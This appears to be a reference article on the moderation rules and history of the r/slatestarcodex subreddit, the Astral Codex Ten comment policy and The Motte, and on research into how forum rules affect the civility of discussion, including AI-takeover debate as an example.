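# Moderation rules and discussion norms of r/slatestarcodex and their effect on debate about AI

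## The subreddit and its written rules

r/slatestarcodex is a discussion forum on Reddit, a website that consists of many thousands of such forums. Reddit calls them subreddits, and each has its own topic, its own rules and its own volunteer moderators. This one serves readers of a blog by Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist on the US West Coast, who launched it in 2013 as Slate Star Codex and has published it since January 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, in *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, gives its usual subjects as reasoning, science, psychiatry, medicine, ethics, genetics, AI, economics and politics. The blog grew out of "the rationalist community", a mostly online subculture whose members try to work out how to tell truth from falsehood, with help from probability theory, cognitive science and AI.

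Alexander neither started the subreddit nor runs it. In *RIP Culture War Thread*, a Slate Star Codex post from February 2019, he writes that a reader set it up some years earlier to discuss the blog's posts and related topics. He became an honorary moderator, which in practice meant removing the occasional piece of spam that nobody else had caught. His friend, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, likewise describes him in *De-sneering my life* as never much more than a figurehead there. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, from 2026, lists the subreddit as "unofficial", alongside a Discord server and a bulletin board.

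Alexander alone moderates comments on the blog's posts (more than 2,000 a week in 2019), using a policy he wrote, while the volunteers moderate the subreddit. The exact wording of the volunteers' rules is unconfirmed, because neither Alexander nor the former moderators who later wrote rules for their own forum reproduce it. It is also unclear whether the volunteers ever adopted Alexander's policy as a rule.

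Alexander's 2019 post outlines the subreddit's rules. The moderators confined arguments about divisive political topics to a single weekly thread, the culture war thread, which left the subreddit early that year. Six volunteers removed spam, slurs, abuse and low-effort trolling from it every day. Alexander credits the thread's better conversations partly to rules that favoured understanding and persuading people over shouting at them and shaming them, though he quotes one participant who remembers the kindness and charity there as "sometimes-forced". For the actual text of written rules, one has to turn to related communities, namely the blog, which has a comment policy, and The Motte, the forum that moderators of the culture war thread founded when it left the subreddit.

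### The two-of-three test

Alexander wrote the comment policy in 2014. Another forum later adopted it and quoted it at length in *The Comment Policy Is "Victorian Sufi Buddha Lite"*. The current version, Astral Codex Ten's *Comments / Register Of Bans*, differs from the quoted text by only a few words where the two overlap. The policy starts from a saying that Alexander jokingly attributes to ancient Sufis and the Buddha before naming its real source, a book of Victorian poetry. The saying is that words should pass three gates before anyone speaks them: is it true, is it necessary, is it kind? Alexander asks that comments pass any two of the three.

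The rule permits three combinations. A comment that is true and necessary may be unkind, but only if the target is "uncontroversially and obviously wrong", the commenter can show this with statistics that everyone accepts, and the false opinion is doing real damage and is so persistent that no gentler refutation would work. A comment that is true and kind may be unnecessary, so people can share something minor as long as they attack nobody. A comment that is kind and necessary may turn out to be false.

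This last pair, kind and necessary, matters most in arguments about the future. Because nobody can be totally sure what is true, Alexander requires anything "controversial, speculative, or highly opinionated" to be both. Kind here means not rushing to insult people who disagree. Necessary means on topic and likely to add more to the discussion than it takes away by starting a fight. A forecast of what AI systems will do in ten years is speculative whichever way it points, so people who make such forecasts and people who mock them can't count on truth to help them pass the two-of-three test, and their comments must be both kind and necessary.

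Threats, most slurs and doxxing (publishing a person's private details) fail the test because they are neither kind nor necessary. Spam needed a separate ban, since a spambot's "this is a wonderful piece of writing" is both true and kind. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander may also ban people who keep voicing very taboo opinions without taking care over phrasing, if the harm to the blog's reputation far exceeds anything the discussion could gain. The register of bans under the policy has six entries, all from two days in 2021, with bans lasting from one day to indefinitely. Alexander lists only the bans he "bothered to record", so the register doesn't show how strictly he enforces the test.

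An invented example illustrates the test. Someone writes that they fear AI systems will one day take control from people, and that they see no sure way to prevent it. Another member answers, "Somebody has watched too many robot films."

The jibe fails all three tests. The commenter is guessing where a stranger got a belief and has no way of knowing whether the guess is true. The jibe is obviously unkind. It is only loosely on topic, gives no reason to think the fear mistaken, and will probably start a quarrel. The commenter might appeal to the clause that allows harshness towards damaging falsehoods, but that clause requires statistics that everybody accepts, and there are none about an event that has not happened.

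The jibe presumably contains a real objection, that the fear rests on fiction rather than on a mechanism. The same member could write: "I don't see how we get from 'very capable' to 'in charge'. These systems run in data centres that companies own and can switch off, and the takeover stories I've read mostly skip that part. What do you think happens at that step?" This version is kind because it insults nobody, and necessary because it identifies the step where the other person's argument needs more work. It may also be wrong, and the test allows for that. The first writer might have a good reply about systems that copy themselves elsewhere before anyone notices, and the specific question makes that reply easy to give.

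The rewrite drops the message that the fear is ridiculous and deserves no answer. Under the policy, a member who sincerely believes that can express it only by arguing for it. The same goes for a believer in AI takeover who wants to tell a sceptic to go away and read something.

### The Motte's rules and the faults behind them

Alexander's test applies to individual comments. The moderators of The Motte, a forum that began as a subreddit in 2019 and now has its own website, instead wrote a long list of rules and gave a reason for each. The Motte's *Rules* is the closest full text to the norms of the old culture war thread. The moderators acknowledge this origin in one place, where they say they still keep culture war topics in a single thread partly because "It's what we did before, and it worked". But The Motte is mainly for discussing the most divisive politics, and its rules are not evidence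 of what r/slatestarcodex's own rules contain.

The kindness rule assumes that people overestimate the offence in remarks aimed at them and underestimate it in remarks aimed at others, so if everyone returns the treatment they get, each reply will be a little harsher than the last. Members must therefore stay kind even to someone who is being mean, and another person's breach of the rules does not excuse their own. They must also be kind, to a lesser degree, to third parties outside the conversation. A related rule lets members state opinions that will offend however carefully they are worded. But if another phrasing would keep the core meaning and sharply reduce the antagonism, members must use it, even if it requires an excessive number of qualifiers.

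The Motte's rule on charity asks members to assume that the people they are talking to, or about, have thought the matter through, and to describe those people's views "in a way they would recognize". This excludes straw men, which are weak versions of a view that are easy to refute. The moderators' objection to them is mostly practical, because they turn the conversation into a string of replies that amount to "no, that's not what I think". The robot-films jibe breaks this rule as well, because it assumes that the other person has not thought at all. The forum's weekly thread has a narrower version of the rule. In The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 30, 2026* (2026), the moderators ask members not to imply that someone said a thing they did not say, "even if you think it follows from what they said". That would apply to a good deal of argument about AI, where it is tempting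 to tell a person who favours faster development that they must not care whether humanity survives.

Members should supply evidence without being asked, "in proportion to how partisan and inflammatory your claim might be". The moderators call this the "hot take" rule, and their reason is again to avoid clutter. If someone makes a startling claim without explaining it, the first half-dozen replies will all ask for an explanation, and the discussion may lose a day waiting for the answer. The scale is odd, since an inflammatory claim isn't necessarily improbable, though the explanation under the rule also mentions claims that are "deeply out of the ordinary or difficult-to-defend". On that reading, the rule applies to both people in the invented exchange, and someone who announces that AI will take over should give an argument before anyone asks for one.

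The rule against low-effort posts concerns the imbalance between a jibe that takes two seconds to write and a useful answer, for people who do not share one's views, that might take half an hour. The moderators say discussion in reply to "three-word shitposts" is basically impossible, and they tell members they are free to leave such posts unanswered.

Bare links are a kind of low-effort post. A member who links to a culture-war discussion on another platform has to give context and explain why it matters to readers of the forum. The Motte's posting guidelines are more exact. In the culture war thread, every link needs either substantial commentary or a submission statement, which briefly explains what the link is and why it merits discussion. Moderators remove links that have neither. Elsewhere on the site, they require a statement for videos, podcasts and images, and appreciate one for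 written articles. Requiring an explanation saves readers' time and discourages what the moderators call weakmanning, which means presenting a real but foolish member of a group as typical. They point out that with millions of people on each side of any large conflict, a single foolish example proves nothing. A bare link is the easiest way to weakman because the poster never has to put the insinuation into words.

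These rules depend on moderators' judgment. The Motte's moderators call their rules "very subjective", override more than 90% of members' reports, and keep a catch-all rule against being "egregiously obnoxious" for people who hunt for loopholes. Moderators elsewhere on Reddit appear to think similarly. Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, analysed interviews with 32 moderators who between them oversaw 123 subreddits. Their idea of good discussion largely matched the norms of civility and reasoned argument in academic theories of deliberation. However, they gave equality a lower priority than keeping out people who act in bad faith, meaning those who break the norms and repeatedly refuse to put things right. Heitmayer treats warnings and temporary bans as part of norm repair. On this view, the member who posted the jibe, received a warning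 and came back with the longer version would be a success for the system. The Motte's moderators likewise describe a temporary ban as a time-out, after which the member comes back.

### Should a forum require steelmanning?

Charity requires people to get an opponent's view right. Steelmanning goes further by answering the strongest version of the opposing argument, even one the opponent never gave. Rationalists widely recommend steelmanning as a habit, but they disagree about whether a forum should demand it.

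Critics object that the usual case for steelmanning supports it as a personal practice but not as a rule for other people's replies. Steelmanning is usually said to improve the thinking of the person who does it, by guarding against dismissing a good idea because someone put it badly. Those who want to make it a rule need a separate argument. The critics add that steelmanning is a poor tool for communication because it leads away from what the other person said. Suppose someone fears a sudden AI takeover, and a helpful commenter answers a stronger argument about people gradually handing decisions over to machines. The commenter may have improved the discussion, but hasn't answered what the first writer believes. Substitutions like this are hard to notice in ordinary English, where repairing a premise can change the conclusion without anyone saying so.

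Some arguments are easier to improve than others for reasons unrelated to their truth, so people who habitually steelman may end up favouring the views they happen to be good at repairing. A duty to engage with the best version of a claim can also shield a weak claim from criticism. If the only example someone offers for a general claim doesn't fit it, pointing that out is a serious criticism, but under a steelmanning rule the author can dismiss it as nitpicking.

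Defenders of steelmanning reply that finding out what is true and useful matters more than who argued well. If a claim holds up once someone repairs the argument for it, everyone should believe it. They also think that people err far more often by being too combative than by being too accommodating, and that blunt criticisms of side points, even when each is reasonable, add up and drive contributors away. Steelmanning stops being a chore, they argue, once most members do it habitually. A member of The Motte blames a decline in that forum on newcomers who never learned the habit. By this account, when someone steelmans a newcomer's view and then argues against it, the newcomer sees only an attack and defends the view harder. This is one person's impression, not backed by data, but it suggests that steelmanning works poorly when only one side understands the practice.

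The critics of steelmanning have the stronger case when the opponent is present. Charity and a direct question, as in the rewritten comment above, then achieve most of what steelmanning would, without the risk of answering the wrong argument. Absent opponents cannot correct a misreading, and it is for them that The Motte comes closest to requiring steelmanning. Members who want to post something that amounts to "Can you believe what Those People did this week?" must either hold back or patiently "contextualize and/or steel-man" the view they are complaining about. Because the rule says "and/or", accurate context is enough without a steelman.

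## The culture war thread and its removal

The moderators of r/slatestarcodex created a weekly culture war thread to keep politics out of the rest of the subreddit. Arguments about Donald Trump, gender, race, communism and fascism aroused the strongest feelings and had begun to take over. Confining them to one thread let people choose whether to read them. This worked for the rest of the subreddit. According to Alexander on Slate Star Codex, most of it went back to cognitive science, medicine and other less polarising subjects.

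To Alexander's surprise, the arguments in the thread soon grew to thousands of comments a week, some of them from people who came from other parts of Reddit and had never heard of the blog. The thread became a community with its own members and norms. Participants discussed the socialist case for and against open borders, the politics of carbon taxes in Washington state, and how the medieval Rule of St Benedict compares with a modern code of conduct. One moderator regularly collected the best posts.

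The Motte's moderators, who kept the single thread, think it helps in two ways. Two people can argue for a hundred posts deep inside a busy thread without attracting a crowd that joins one side. People who come for the one topic they feel strongly about also have to skim past the others, which the moderators believe keeps tempers down. They offer no data for either effect.

Alexander admits that he rarely read the thread himself, and he relies on participants to say what was good about it. One called it the most civil forum for such arguments he had seen, though he agreed with nearly every criticism of it. Another complained of "full-time opinionated idiots squabbling" but found insights there that he had seen nowhere else online. A third asked people to compare it with ordinary political talk on the internet rather than with an ideal. These participants had all stayed, and people who gave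 up on the thread describe it differently.

### Who took part

Many critics called the thread right-wing, and Alexander answered them with figures from his survey of Slate Star Codex readers. Among respondents who took part in the thread, 51% placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre, with slightly fewer than two Democrats for every Republican. Only about 14% viewed Trump even somewhat favourably, while about 40% of Americans approved of him at the time. Few called themselves plain conservatives. Those on the right were more often libertarians or neoreactionaries (who distrust democracy and prefer rule by technocrats). As for the views that critics found most objectionable, 13% of participants were against homosexuality, 9% opposed using trans people's preferred pronouns, 7% identified with the alt-right (a loose far-right movement), and one person identified as a neo-Nazi.

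These figures describe people who chose to answer the blog's survey, which Reddit users who had never heard of the blog probably never saw. A bigger problem is that the survey doesn't measure how often each person comments, which affects what readers of the thread see. If 51 left-leaning members write one comment each and 49 right-leaning members write three each, 74% of the comments come from the right even though the membership is balanced.

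An anonymous critic raised this objection under Aaronson's post about the closure. The critic had argued in the thread for more than two years and said that most of its frequent commenters were right-wing. The critic's best systematic evidence was a survey of commenters on the blog itself, in which right-wingers outnumber left-wingers among frequent commenters only. The critic conceded that the blog's commenters are a different group from the subreddit's members.

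Alexander did look at comments as well as people, but not at many. He picked ten at random and judged four neutral, three left-wing or liberal and three conservative. Three out of ten is compatible with a true conservative share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. When somebody alleged a blatant bias against transgender people, he went through three weeks of threads for mentions of the subject and found five, none of them hostile. That is a strangely small number for threads of several thousand comments, and he doesn't explain how he searched. (Reddit at first loads only part of a long thread, which may have something to do with it.)

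The critic also objected to random samples because most comments in any thread have little substance. To detect a slant, someone would have to sample only comments that take a position on a subject such as race or Trump, and then check how readers voted on them. Neither side did this. The critic linked to a few examples, including a calm defence of white nationalism that had drawn praise and hardly any counterargument, and described them as cherry-picked.

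Alexander suspects that most of the people who complained to him were San Francisco Bay Area liberals who had never used a forum with a substantial right-wing presence. He also suspects that the thread looked different depending on whether readers sorted comments by top, new or controversial. Both suggestions are plausible and compatible with the critic's account. The figures are enough to refute the claim Alexander kept hearing, that the thread consisted entirely of the far right, but they don't show whether right-wing comments outnumbered left-wing ones or which kind readers upvoted more.

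### Why Alexander asked for the closure

Although Alexander neither created nor ran the subreddit, people who hated the thread targeted him. In his account on Slate Star Codex, strangers shamed him on Twitter as a Nazi, posted his real name, and told his friends to drop him. One person offered money for information that would discredit him, and another phoned the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired. When he wrote a light-hearted post about mathematics and eating corn, readers on a mathematics subreddit argued about whether anyone should link to his site. He says some of this resulted from his own opinions and bad judgment. But as he grew more careful in his writing, the thread came up more often in the threats.

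Much of the mockery came from r/SneerClub, a subreddit devoted to ridiculing Alexander, his readers and the wider rationalist community. Aaronson, another of its targets, said it had about two thousand members and accused them of making nastiness and bad faith their explicit principles. He said they used the thread as an endless supply of inflammatory comments to hold against Alexander, who hadn't seen most of them. But some of the subreddit's readers came from the community it mocks. The anonymous critic had started reading it as a relief from the thread, and another commenter under the same post had joined because its criticisms seemed basically right.

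Alexander eventually had what he calls a nervous breakdown, though not an especially severe one. He kept working but avoided all other human contact for a couple of weeks. Friends, including Aaronson, advised him to cut ties with the thread, for their sake as well as his. He also had new reasons to think that the blog could contribute to subjects he considered important (AI, effective charity and the study of how science is done), and he expected that to be harder while he was at the centre of a harassment campaign.

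In October 2018 he asked some of the moderators about moving the thread to a forum without the blog's name on it. The first few he approached liked the idea. One of them, who taught at a college and had nothing to do with the thread, felt that his job was at risk as long as the subreddit was associated with the thread. The moderators most involved with the thread strongly opposed the move, arguing that the thread was a rare place for good conversation about important topics, that the great majority of its comments and commenters were inoffensive, and that giving way would reward the harassers. The top moderators and some other stakeholders voted five to four to remove the thread. Working out the details took another three months.

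The opponents were right about the reward, at least in the short run, since a post on the mocking subreddit declared victory after the closure. Aaronson answers that nobody lost any freedom of speech, because the thread continued elsewhere, and that the mockers lost their best weapon. Early activity supports his first point. ZorbaTHut, cjet79 and baj2235, three moderators who had wanted to keep the thread, set up r/TheMotte to host it, and after a week the new subreddit's top post had 4,243 comments.

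### What rules about manner cannot remove

Alexander concludes from this that civility rules anywhere will let through some appalling opinions. Moderators can easily remove spam, bots, slurs, trolls and abuse, he writes on Slate Star Codex, but that still leaves people who argue for such opinions honestly and politely. His main example is a man who wants society to accept paedophilia and posts under every article about sexual minorities. The man uses no slurs, cites studies and is as courteous as anyone else, so a moderator who enforces only rules about manner has no grounds to delete his comments.

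Alexander argues that people who dislike the host will publicise the worst comments, so even if these make up only 1% of a comment section, they are all the public hears about it. If the host bans the paedophile, he says, the same people will move on to the next most offensive opinion, and then the next, until only praise for the authorities is left. Alexander thinks this is why the *New York Times* restricted comments on controversial articles and why CNN, NPR and many others closed their comment sections, despite what they said about resources or valuing conversation.

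Alexander is guessing at the newspapers' motives. The chain of bans is the weakest part of his argument, since he gives no example of a forum that went through the whole chain. Many forums ban a few opinions and stop there. Alexander has moved a little toward that approach himself, with the clause on taboo opinions in Astral Codex Ten's comment policy.

The central claim, that rules about how people argue don't restrict what they argue for, is harder to dispute, and the thread's critics mostly share it. They disagree with Alexander about where the harm falls. He worries about the host's reputation, while the anonymous critic on Aaronson's blog was worried about the debate itself. The critic described people who sounded calm and rational, agreed that online feminism sometimes goes too far, and then concluded that black people are genetically inferior and that ethnically pure states are a good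 idea.

Aaronson replied that he had spent some hours reading the thread and found that, as often as not, somebody further down had calmly argued against the noxious comments or gently mocked them. He thought that few places on the internet still worked that way and that they might be worth preserving. The critic answered that he or she had been one of the people arguing back, and had lost. The critic said that the opponents were more numerous and had unlimited time, and that other liberals left because they had better things to do, which made the remaining few even more outnumbered. After two years the critic gave up too.

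One person's bitterness is weak evidence about a thread that one participant boasted had more than 15,000 members. But the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone breaking a rule, because who is still posting at the end depends on patience and spare time, which civility rules don't affect.

A similar complaint came up later at The Motte, after it had moved to its own website. One member argued that a few people with an agenda were wearing everyone else out, because no neutral reader had spent a thousand hours preparing for the same dispute. The member called the result "evaporative cooling", meaning that the more moderate members of a group leave first and the remainder grows more extreme. The member proposed a quota, under which moderators would close a topic for a couple of days once it had taken up enough room. Others disputed the facts. One asked which threads the complaint referred to, and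 the member conceded that the flood of posts "might just be in my head". Another recalled a recent thread of enormous posts denying the Holocaust, which had been tedious to scroll past but hadn't dominated the week.

The same discussion soon became an example of the problem. A member who denies that the Nazis murdered Jews in gas chambers defended his conduct at length. Opponents accused him of making dozens of specific claims that only an expert could check, ignoring the answers and repeating the claims elsewhere. He replied that critics of taboo views face an impossible standard, because people fault them for offering either too little evidence or too much. The Motte's rule on supplying evidence does little to prevent this, since the denier had plenty of material to post and the work of checking it falls on others. Members can ignore a two-second jibe, but many are reluctant to leave a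 long, footnoted falsehood unanswered.

*Motte & Grateful*, an essay by a moderator, is more optimistic. It describes trolls who come for a quick angry reaction, receive earnest essays in reply and leave exhausted. Such replies probably do discourage people who want a quick reaction, but they would not discourage someone who wants an audience for a cause and enjoys writing essays. The Motte's rules do discourage posting on a single subject, but they are easy to satisfy. A member who has made reasonable comments on three different subjects in the past two weeks is probably safe. One participant in the discussion of axe-grinders still saw a use in letting Holocaust deniers post, because it showed readers their best arguments and tactics, but this does not address the original complaint, which was about readers who leave.

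### The forums that followed

The thread's departure was the first of several splits. A member of The Motte wrote in a summary that the subreddit CultureWarRoundup favoured right-wing views but split off mainly over how people should argue. TheSchism, by contrast, was openly political from the start and grew out of quarrels about Kyle Rittenhouse, who shot three people, killing two, during unrest in Wisconsin in 2020.

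Data Secrets Lox, a bulletin board outside Reddit, had a different origin. In June 2020 Alexander (2020) took down Slate Star Codex because a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his real name. This left its commenters without a place to talk, and some had no Reddit account and didn't want one. The board gave them one in the months before Astral Codex Ten opened. In a July 2022 note preserved on the archive page *Data Secrets Lox*, Alexander thanks Cassander and Johan Larson for founding and moderating the board and Obormot for the technical work. The board allows culture war topics but has never been only for them.

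The Motte left Reddit in 2022. This time the pressure came from Reddit itself. *Community fission*, Reagle's class talk on groups that abandoned Reddit, quotes ZorbaTHut's complaint that Reddit had removed a comment for discussing the meaning of different kinds of parentheses. The comment was presumably about the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. ZorbaTHut concluded that the community had to leave to survive. Alexander reported the move in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 244* and noted that the main weekly thread on the new site already had 1,766 comments.

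Reagle discusses The Motte alongside r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters that also moved to its own site. Savvas Zannettou, one of the researchers who studied that move, said its users became more toxic and more radicalised afterwards. The two forums had very different purposes and rules, so this is at most a reason to check whether the same happened at The Motte. *Motte & Grateful* cites a survey in which the most common type of member was a libertarian who had voted for Hillary Clinton. Like Alexander's survey, it counted people rather than comments.

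The essay also quotes Alexander's warning that communities founded on a promise never to hunt witches end up with "three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". Each move probably strengthened that kind of selection. A reader of a psychiatry blog might have come across the thread by accident in 2018, whereas a separate website mostly gets people who go looking for it.

r/slatestarcodex seems to have kept some kind of ban on culture war topics after the thread left. The evidence comes from people with a grievance. In the discussion of axe-grinders, one member of The Motte alleged that enforcement of the subreddit's "no culture war" rule had "completely vanished", to the benefit of left-wing users, and another accused the left of having taken the subreddit over. Neither offered a count. A reader who commented on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 had a better opinion of the place and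 praised its members' good faith and, even more, their thoughtfulness, but hadn't been there long enough to say whether it had changed.

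## What counts and experiments show about discussion rules

The largest count of comments from this community covers the blog, not the subreddit. In *Your Review* (2025), a finalist in Astral Codex Ten's review contest, an anonymous reader tried to find out whether the blog's comment sections had got worse. The reader downloaded 2,460 posts published since 2013, leaving out threads for paying subscribers. These posts had about 1.8 million comments by some 24,000 people, about 40% of whom had commented only once. The reader assumes that these are the best comments on the internet and declines to compare them with Reddit's. The figures can therefore show how the blog changed over time, but not whether it is more civil than other places.

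### Four measures of a comment section

The reader scored the comments for depth of reply, willingness to discuss sensitive topics, politeness and complexity.

Depth is the number of earlier comments above a given comment in its chain of replies, so a reply to a reply has a depth of two. Average depth was highest in 2025, but the share of comments that nobody answered has also risen slowly since its low in 2016. Conversations now run longer once they start, though a larger share of comments fail to start one. Average depth gives a lot of weight to long exchanges between two people. The reader thinks that is a merit, because it takes time to find out where two people really disagree. Whether it is a merit depends on the people, since the Holocaust denier who wore out members of The Motte would also have scored very well.

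To measure discussion of sensitive topics, the reader listed relevant words and counted the comments that contained at least one. The share was usually around 9%, with a noisy peak in 2016 or 2017 and a low when Astral Codex Ten opened. The reader noticed too late that the search for words beginning with "trans" had also picked up "transport" and "transparent". A worse problem is that a comment repeating the accepted view counts the same as one disputing it.

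The politeness measure is a toxicity score from toxic-bert, a language model made by the online safety company Unitary. The score peaked near 0.04 in 2013, fell during the Slate Star Codex years to about 0.01 in 2021, and has risen since. A score of 0.04 means the model estimates a 4% chance that someone would find a typical comment toxic. One comment with that score explains, a little coldly, why an employer won't wait a year for a new programmer to get good. The reader also counted uses of a few crude insults, which rose and fell roughly in step with the score, so the score reflects real differences in the comments.

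Still, all the movement is at the very bottom of the scale, where classifiers are least reliable. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) checked a different classifier, Google's Perspective API, against human ratings of Reddit comments. Of the comments that Perspective's general toxicity model scored above 0.9, people rated only about half as toxic. For accounts with no extremely toxic comments, at most 29% of the flagged comments in a hand-checked sample were really toxic. Toxic-bert may do better, but a high proportion of any classifier's flags will be false alarms in a forum where rudeness is rare. Classifiers will also miss polite contempt, such as the jibe about robot films, which contains no rude word and would probably score close to zero.

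Deleted comments are missing too. Alexander removed all the comments on one post about Trump, and the reader remembers that comment section as a strong candidate for the most toxic ever. Deletion lowers the toxicity score even if nobody behaves better. One person can also raise the score. The most toxic discussion after the early years ranks there because of a single newcomer, apparently an entrepreneur who had declared himself enlightened and came to fight with everyone who doubted it.

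Complexity combines several measures, including comment length, long words, variety of vocabulary and the years of schooling a text requires. In 2017, comments were longest and long words most common. Vocabulary was also most repetitive that year, the opposite of what the reader expected. The reader then decided that repetition was a good sign here, because people who define their terms carefully keep using them. That may well be right, but the vocabulary measure can't confirm anything, because the reader reversed its meaning to fit the result.

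If all four qualities count equally, comments from 2016 to 2018 score best, and those from 2025 score slightly above average. The reader gives the 2025 comments a B+, partly because most of the measures are improving and partly, as the reader admits, out of love for the subreddit. The reader also concedes that the highest-scoring comment in the collection is nothing special.

### The break in 2016

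The number of comments per post rose until April 2016, then dropped to between 400 and 600 for about three years. It was lower still, at 300 to 400, when the blog moved to the publishing platform Substack in 2021, and had recovered by 2024. All four measures changed direction in 2021, which is easy to explain because Alexander had barely posted for months, the new site loaded comments slowly, and it brought in different readers. The break around 2016 is harder to explain, and by the reader's own tally only two and a half of the measures changed direction then.

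The fall in comments per post on the blog may be partly due to a rule Alexander introduced in February 2016, when he asked people to take culture war topics to the thread on r/slatestarcodex. The reader rejects this explanation because comments per post kept rising for two more months and did not recover when the thread closed in 2019. The timing is a fair objection, but the lack of recovery is a weaker one, since the thread's participants could go to The Motte instead of returning to the blog.

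The reader settles on two causes. After April 2016, Alexander began posting open threads, which have no set topic, twice a week instead of every two weeks. This spread the same people over four times as many threads. Meanwhile, discussion of Trump, who came up in about 11% of comments in January 2017, displaced the arguments about gender that regulars had learned to conduct well.

Critics who replied on Astral Codex Ten attributed more of the change to the open threads. One suspected that they caused all of the 2016 break. Another, who had run a blog inside those threads in 2017, thought there were several causes, but that the new schedule probably explained the changes in comments per post and depth of reply. When a new thread opens, people stop checking the old one, so reply chains stay short and more comments go unanswered. The same critic suggested that complexity peaked in 2017 because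 long, laborious posts were in fashion then. The critic also pointed out that everybody had noticed the change in 2021, but nobody who was there in 2016 was saying they had noticed one then.

The author replied that the pattern remains, with more noise, when the open threads are removed from the data, so the break isn't just an effect of averaging in more threads of a different kind. The author admits that this doesn't refute the critics, because if frequent open threads changed people's habits, the new habits would also appear under other posts. The author could think of no test that would separate the two explanations, except another big change in how often open threads appear.

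The open threads alone are the simpler explanation for the drop in comments per post, and they fit its timing almost to the month. The author also found no similar disturbance around Trump's second election in 2024 and takes this to mean that commenters had learned to cope, but the finding is equally consistent with Trump never having been the cause. If the critics are right, a scheduling decision that nobody thought of as a rule affected the discussion more than anything in the comment policy.

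These figures do not show the policy's effect. Toxicity scores fell for years after Alexander wrote it and then rose, while the wording hardly changed. Attributing the fall to the policy would require a comparison with a similar blog that lacked one.

### Do rules change people or select them?

A forum with strict rules may be civil because the rules make its members behave better than they otherwise would. If so, copying the rules will improve the manners of another forum's existing members. The rules may instead keep rude people away without changing anyone's behaviour, in which case copying them will bring in different people. Or the founders may have been civil from the start and written down how they already talked, in which case copying the rules will do nothing.

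The clearest evidence that displaying rules has an effect comes from an experiment on r/science, a subreddit that had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators at the time. J. Nathan Matias ran the experiment and reported it in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016). For 29 days, software placed a message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The message, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off topic. It also gave the number of moderators and said that they "encourage respectful discussion". The moderators altered the subreddit's code so that they could not see which discussions carried the message, since knowing might have affected their decisions. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions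 of journal articles and 62,457 comments, 18,264 of them from newcomers.

Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The message raised this by about 8.4 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, although some people had expected strict rules to scare newcomers off.

If newcomers posted 200 comments without the message, moderators would leave 105 up and remove 95. With the message, newcomers would post 340 comments, and moderators would leave about 207 up and remove about 133. The number of acceptable comments would almost double, but so many more newcomers would join in that moderators would also have more to remove.

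The experiment can't separate changed behaviour from changed membership. Using the same numbers, suppose the original 200 comments would have been the same either way. If 73% of the extra 140 comments were acceptable, the whole improvement would still appear without anyone changing their behaviour. The abstract of the published paper, *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, says the message influenced both how people behaved and who joined. Matias's own summary is rightly more cautious, because the software recorded only accounts that commented and so missed anyone who read the rules and left.

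In an earlier analysis of the data, Matias (2016) also looked at 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where a message cut newcomer comments by about 65%. The sample is tiny, and Matias hadn't planned the comparison. The message was also longer and told students and academics how to get a label showing their expertise, which may have made everyone else think the session wasn't for them. Across all commenters, including regulars, displaying the rules raised the share of acceptable comments by only 2.2 percentage points.

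Polite reminders that threaten no penalty have done worse. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) randomly assigned 520 people in the United States to six private subreddits, where they discussed politics for four weeks. In two of the six, reminders asked them to stay civil, respectful and on topic. Toxicity did not fall, though it was low everywhere to begin with, and two subreddits are too few to detect a small effect. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using an imitation news feed, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message threatened deletion and mentioned 1,200 people ready to carry it out. That threat may be why it worked better,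 but the three experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) follows the same people over time to see whether enforcement changes their behavior. It studies ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Moderators there removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Someone who has just lost their temper may calm down without a moderator's help, so simply comparing behavior before and after a removal would be misleading. But moderators often take hours to act, and some people keep commenting in the meantime. The researchers used that delay to separate the effect of writing a bad comment from the effect of having it removed.

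Removal made people less likely to break the rules again straight away, but the researchers found no evidence that it made their language less toxic or their arguments more persuasive. So moderators can get people to comply with the rules, at least very active members who stay, but being charitable towards opponents demands a good deal more than compliance.

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, went furthest in separating the explanations. They studied political subreddits whose levels of toxicity were stable but differed from the average. For each one, they compared four things:

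- **Self-selection:** how toxic future members were elsewhere in the month before joining, compared with people who didn't join.
- **Learning before entry:** how toxic members' first comments were, compared with their own comments elsewhere the month before.
- **Retention:** the first comments of people who stayed, compared with those of people who left after one.
- **Learning after entry:** all the comments that people who stayed made in their first month, compared with their first.

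If, in a hypothetical polite subreddit, 10% of comments by people who never join are toxic, compared with 9% of comments by people about to join and 5% of first comments, then self-selection accounts for one point of the difference and learning before entry for four. The real data were broadly similar, with learning before entry mattering most and self-selection second. People had adjusted before anyone in the subreddit had replied to them or deleted their comments.

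The adjustment was local, as the same people kept posting toxic comments in other political subreddits at their old rate. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) likewise reports that regulars of left-wing and socialist communities, which had little toxicity, became more toxic when they posted elsewhere.

The researchers could not recover 57% of the comments that moderators had removed. Most of these disappeared within seconds, probably deleted by bots. The worst first comments are therefore probably missing, which would make newcomers look better adjusted than they were. The researchers also can't tell whether people learned from the written rules or from reading a few threads.

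Selection continues after people join a forum. Oswald and colleagues found in their surveys that people who thought the discussion toxic were the most likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, the people who thought it toxic wrote more. A forum can therefore come to be dominated by those who mind hostility least. The anonymous critic said something similar had happened in the culture war thread.

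### Strict forums and unwritten norms

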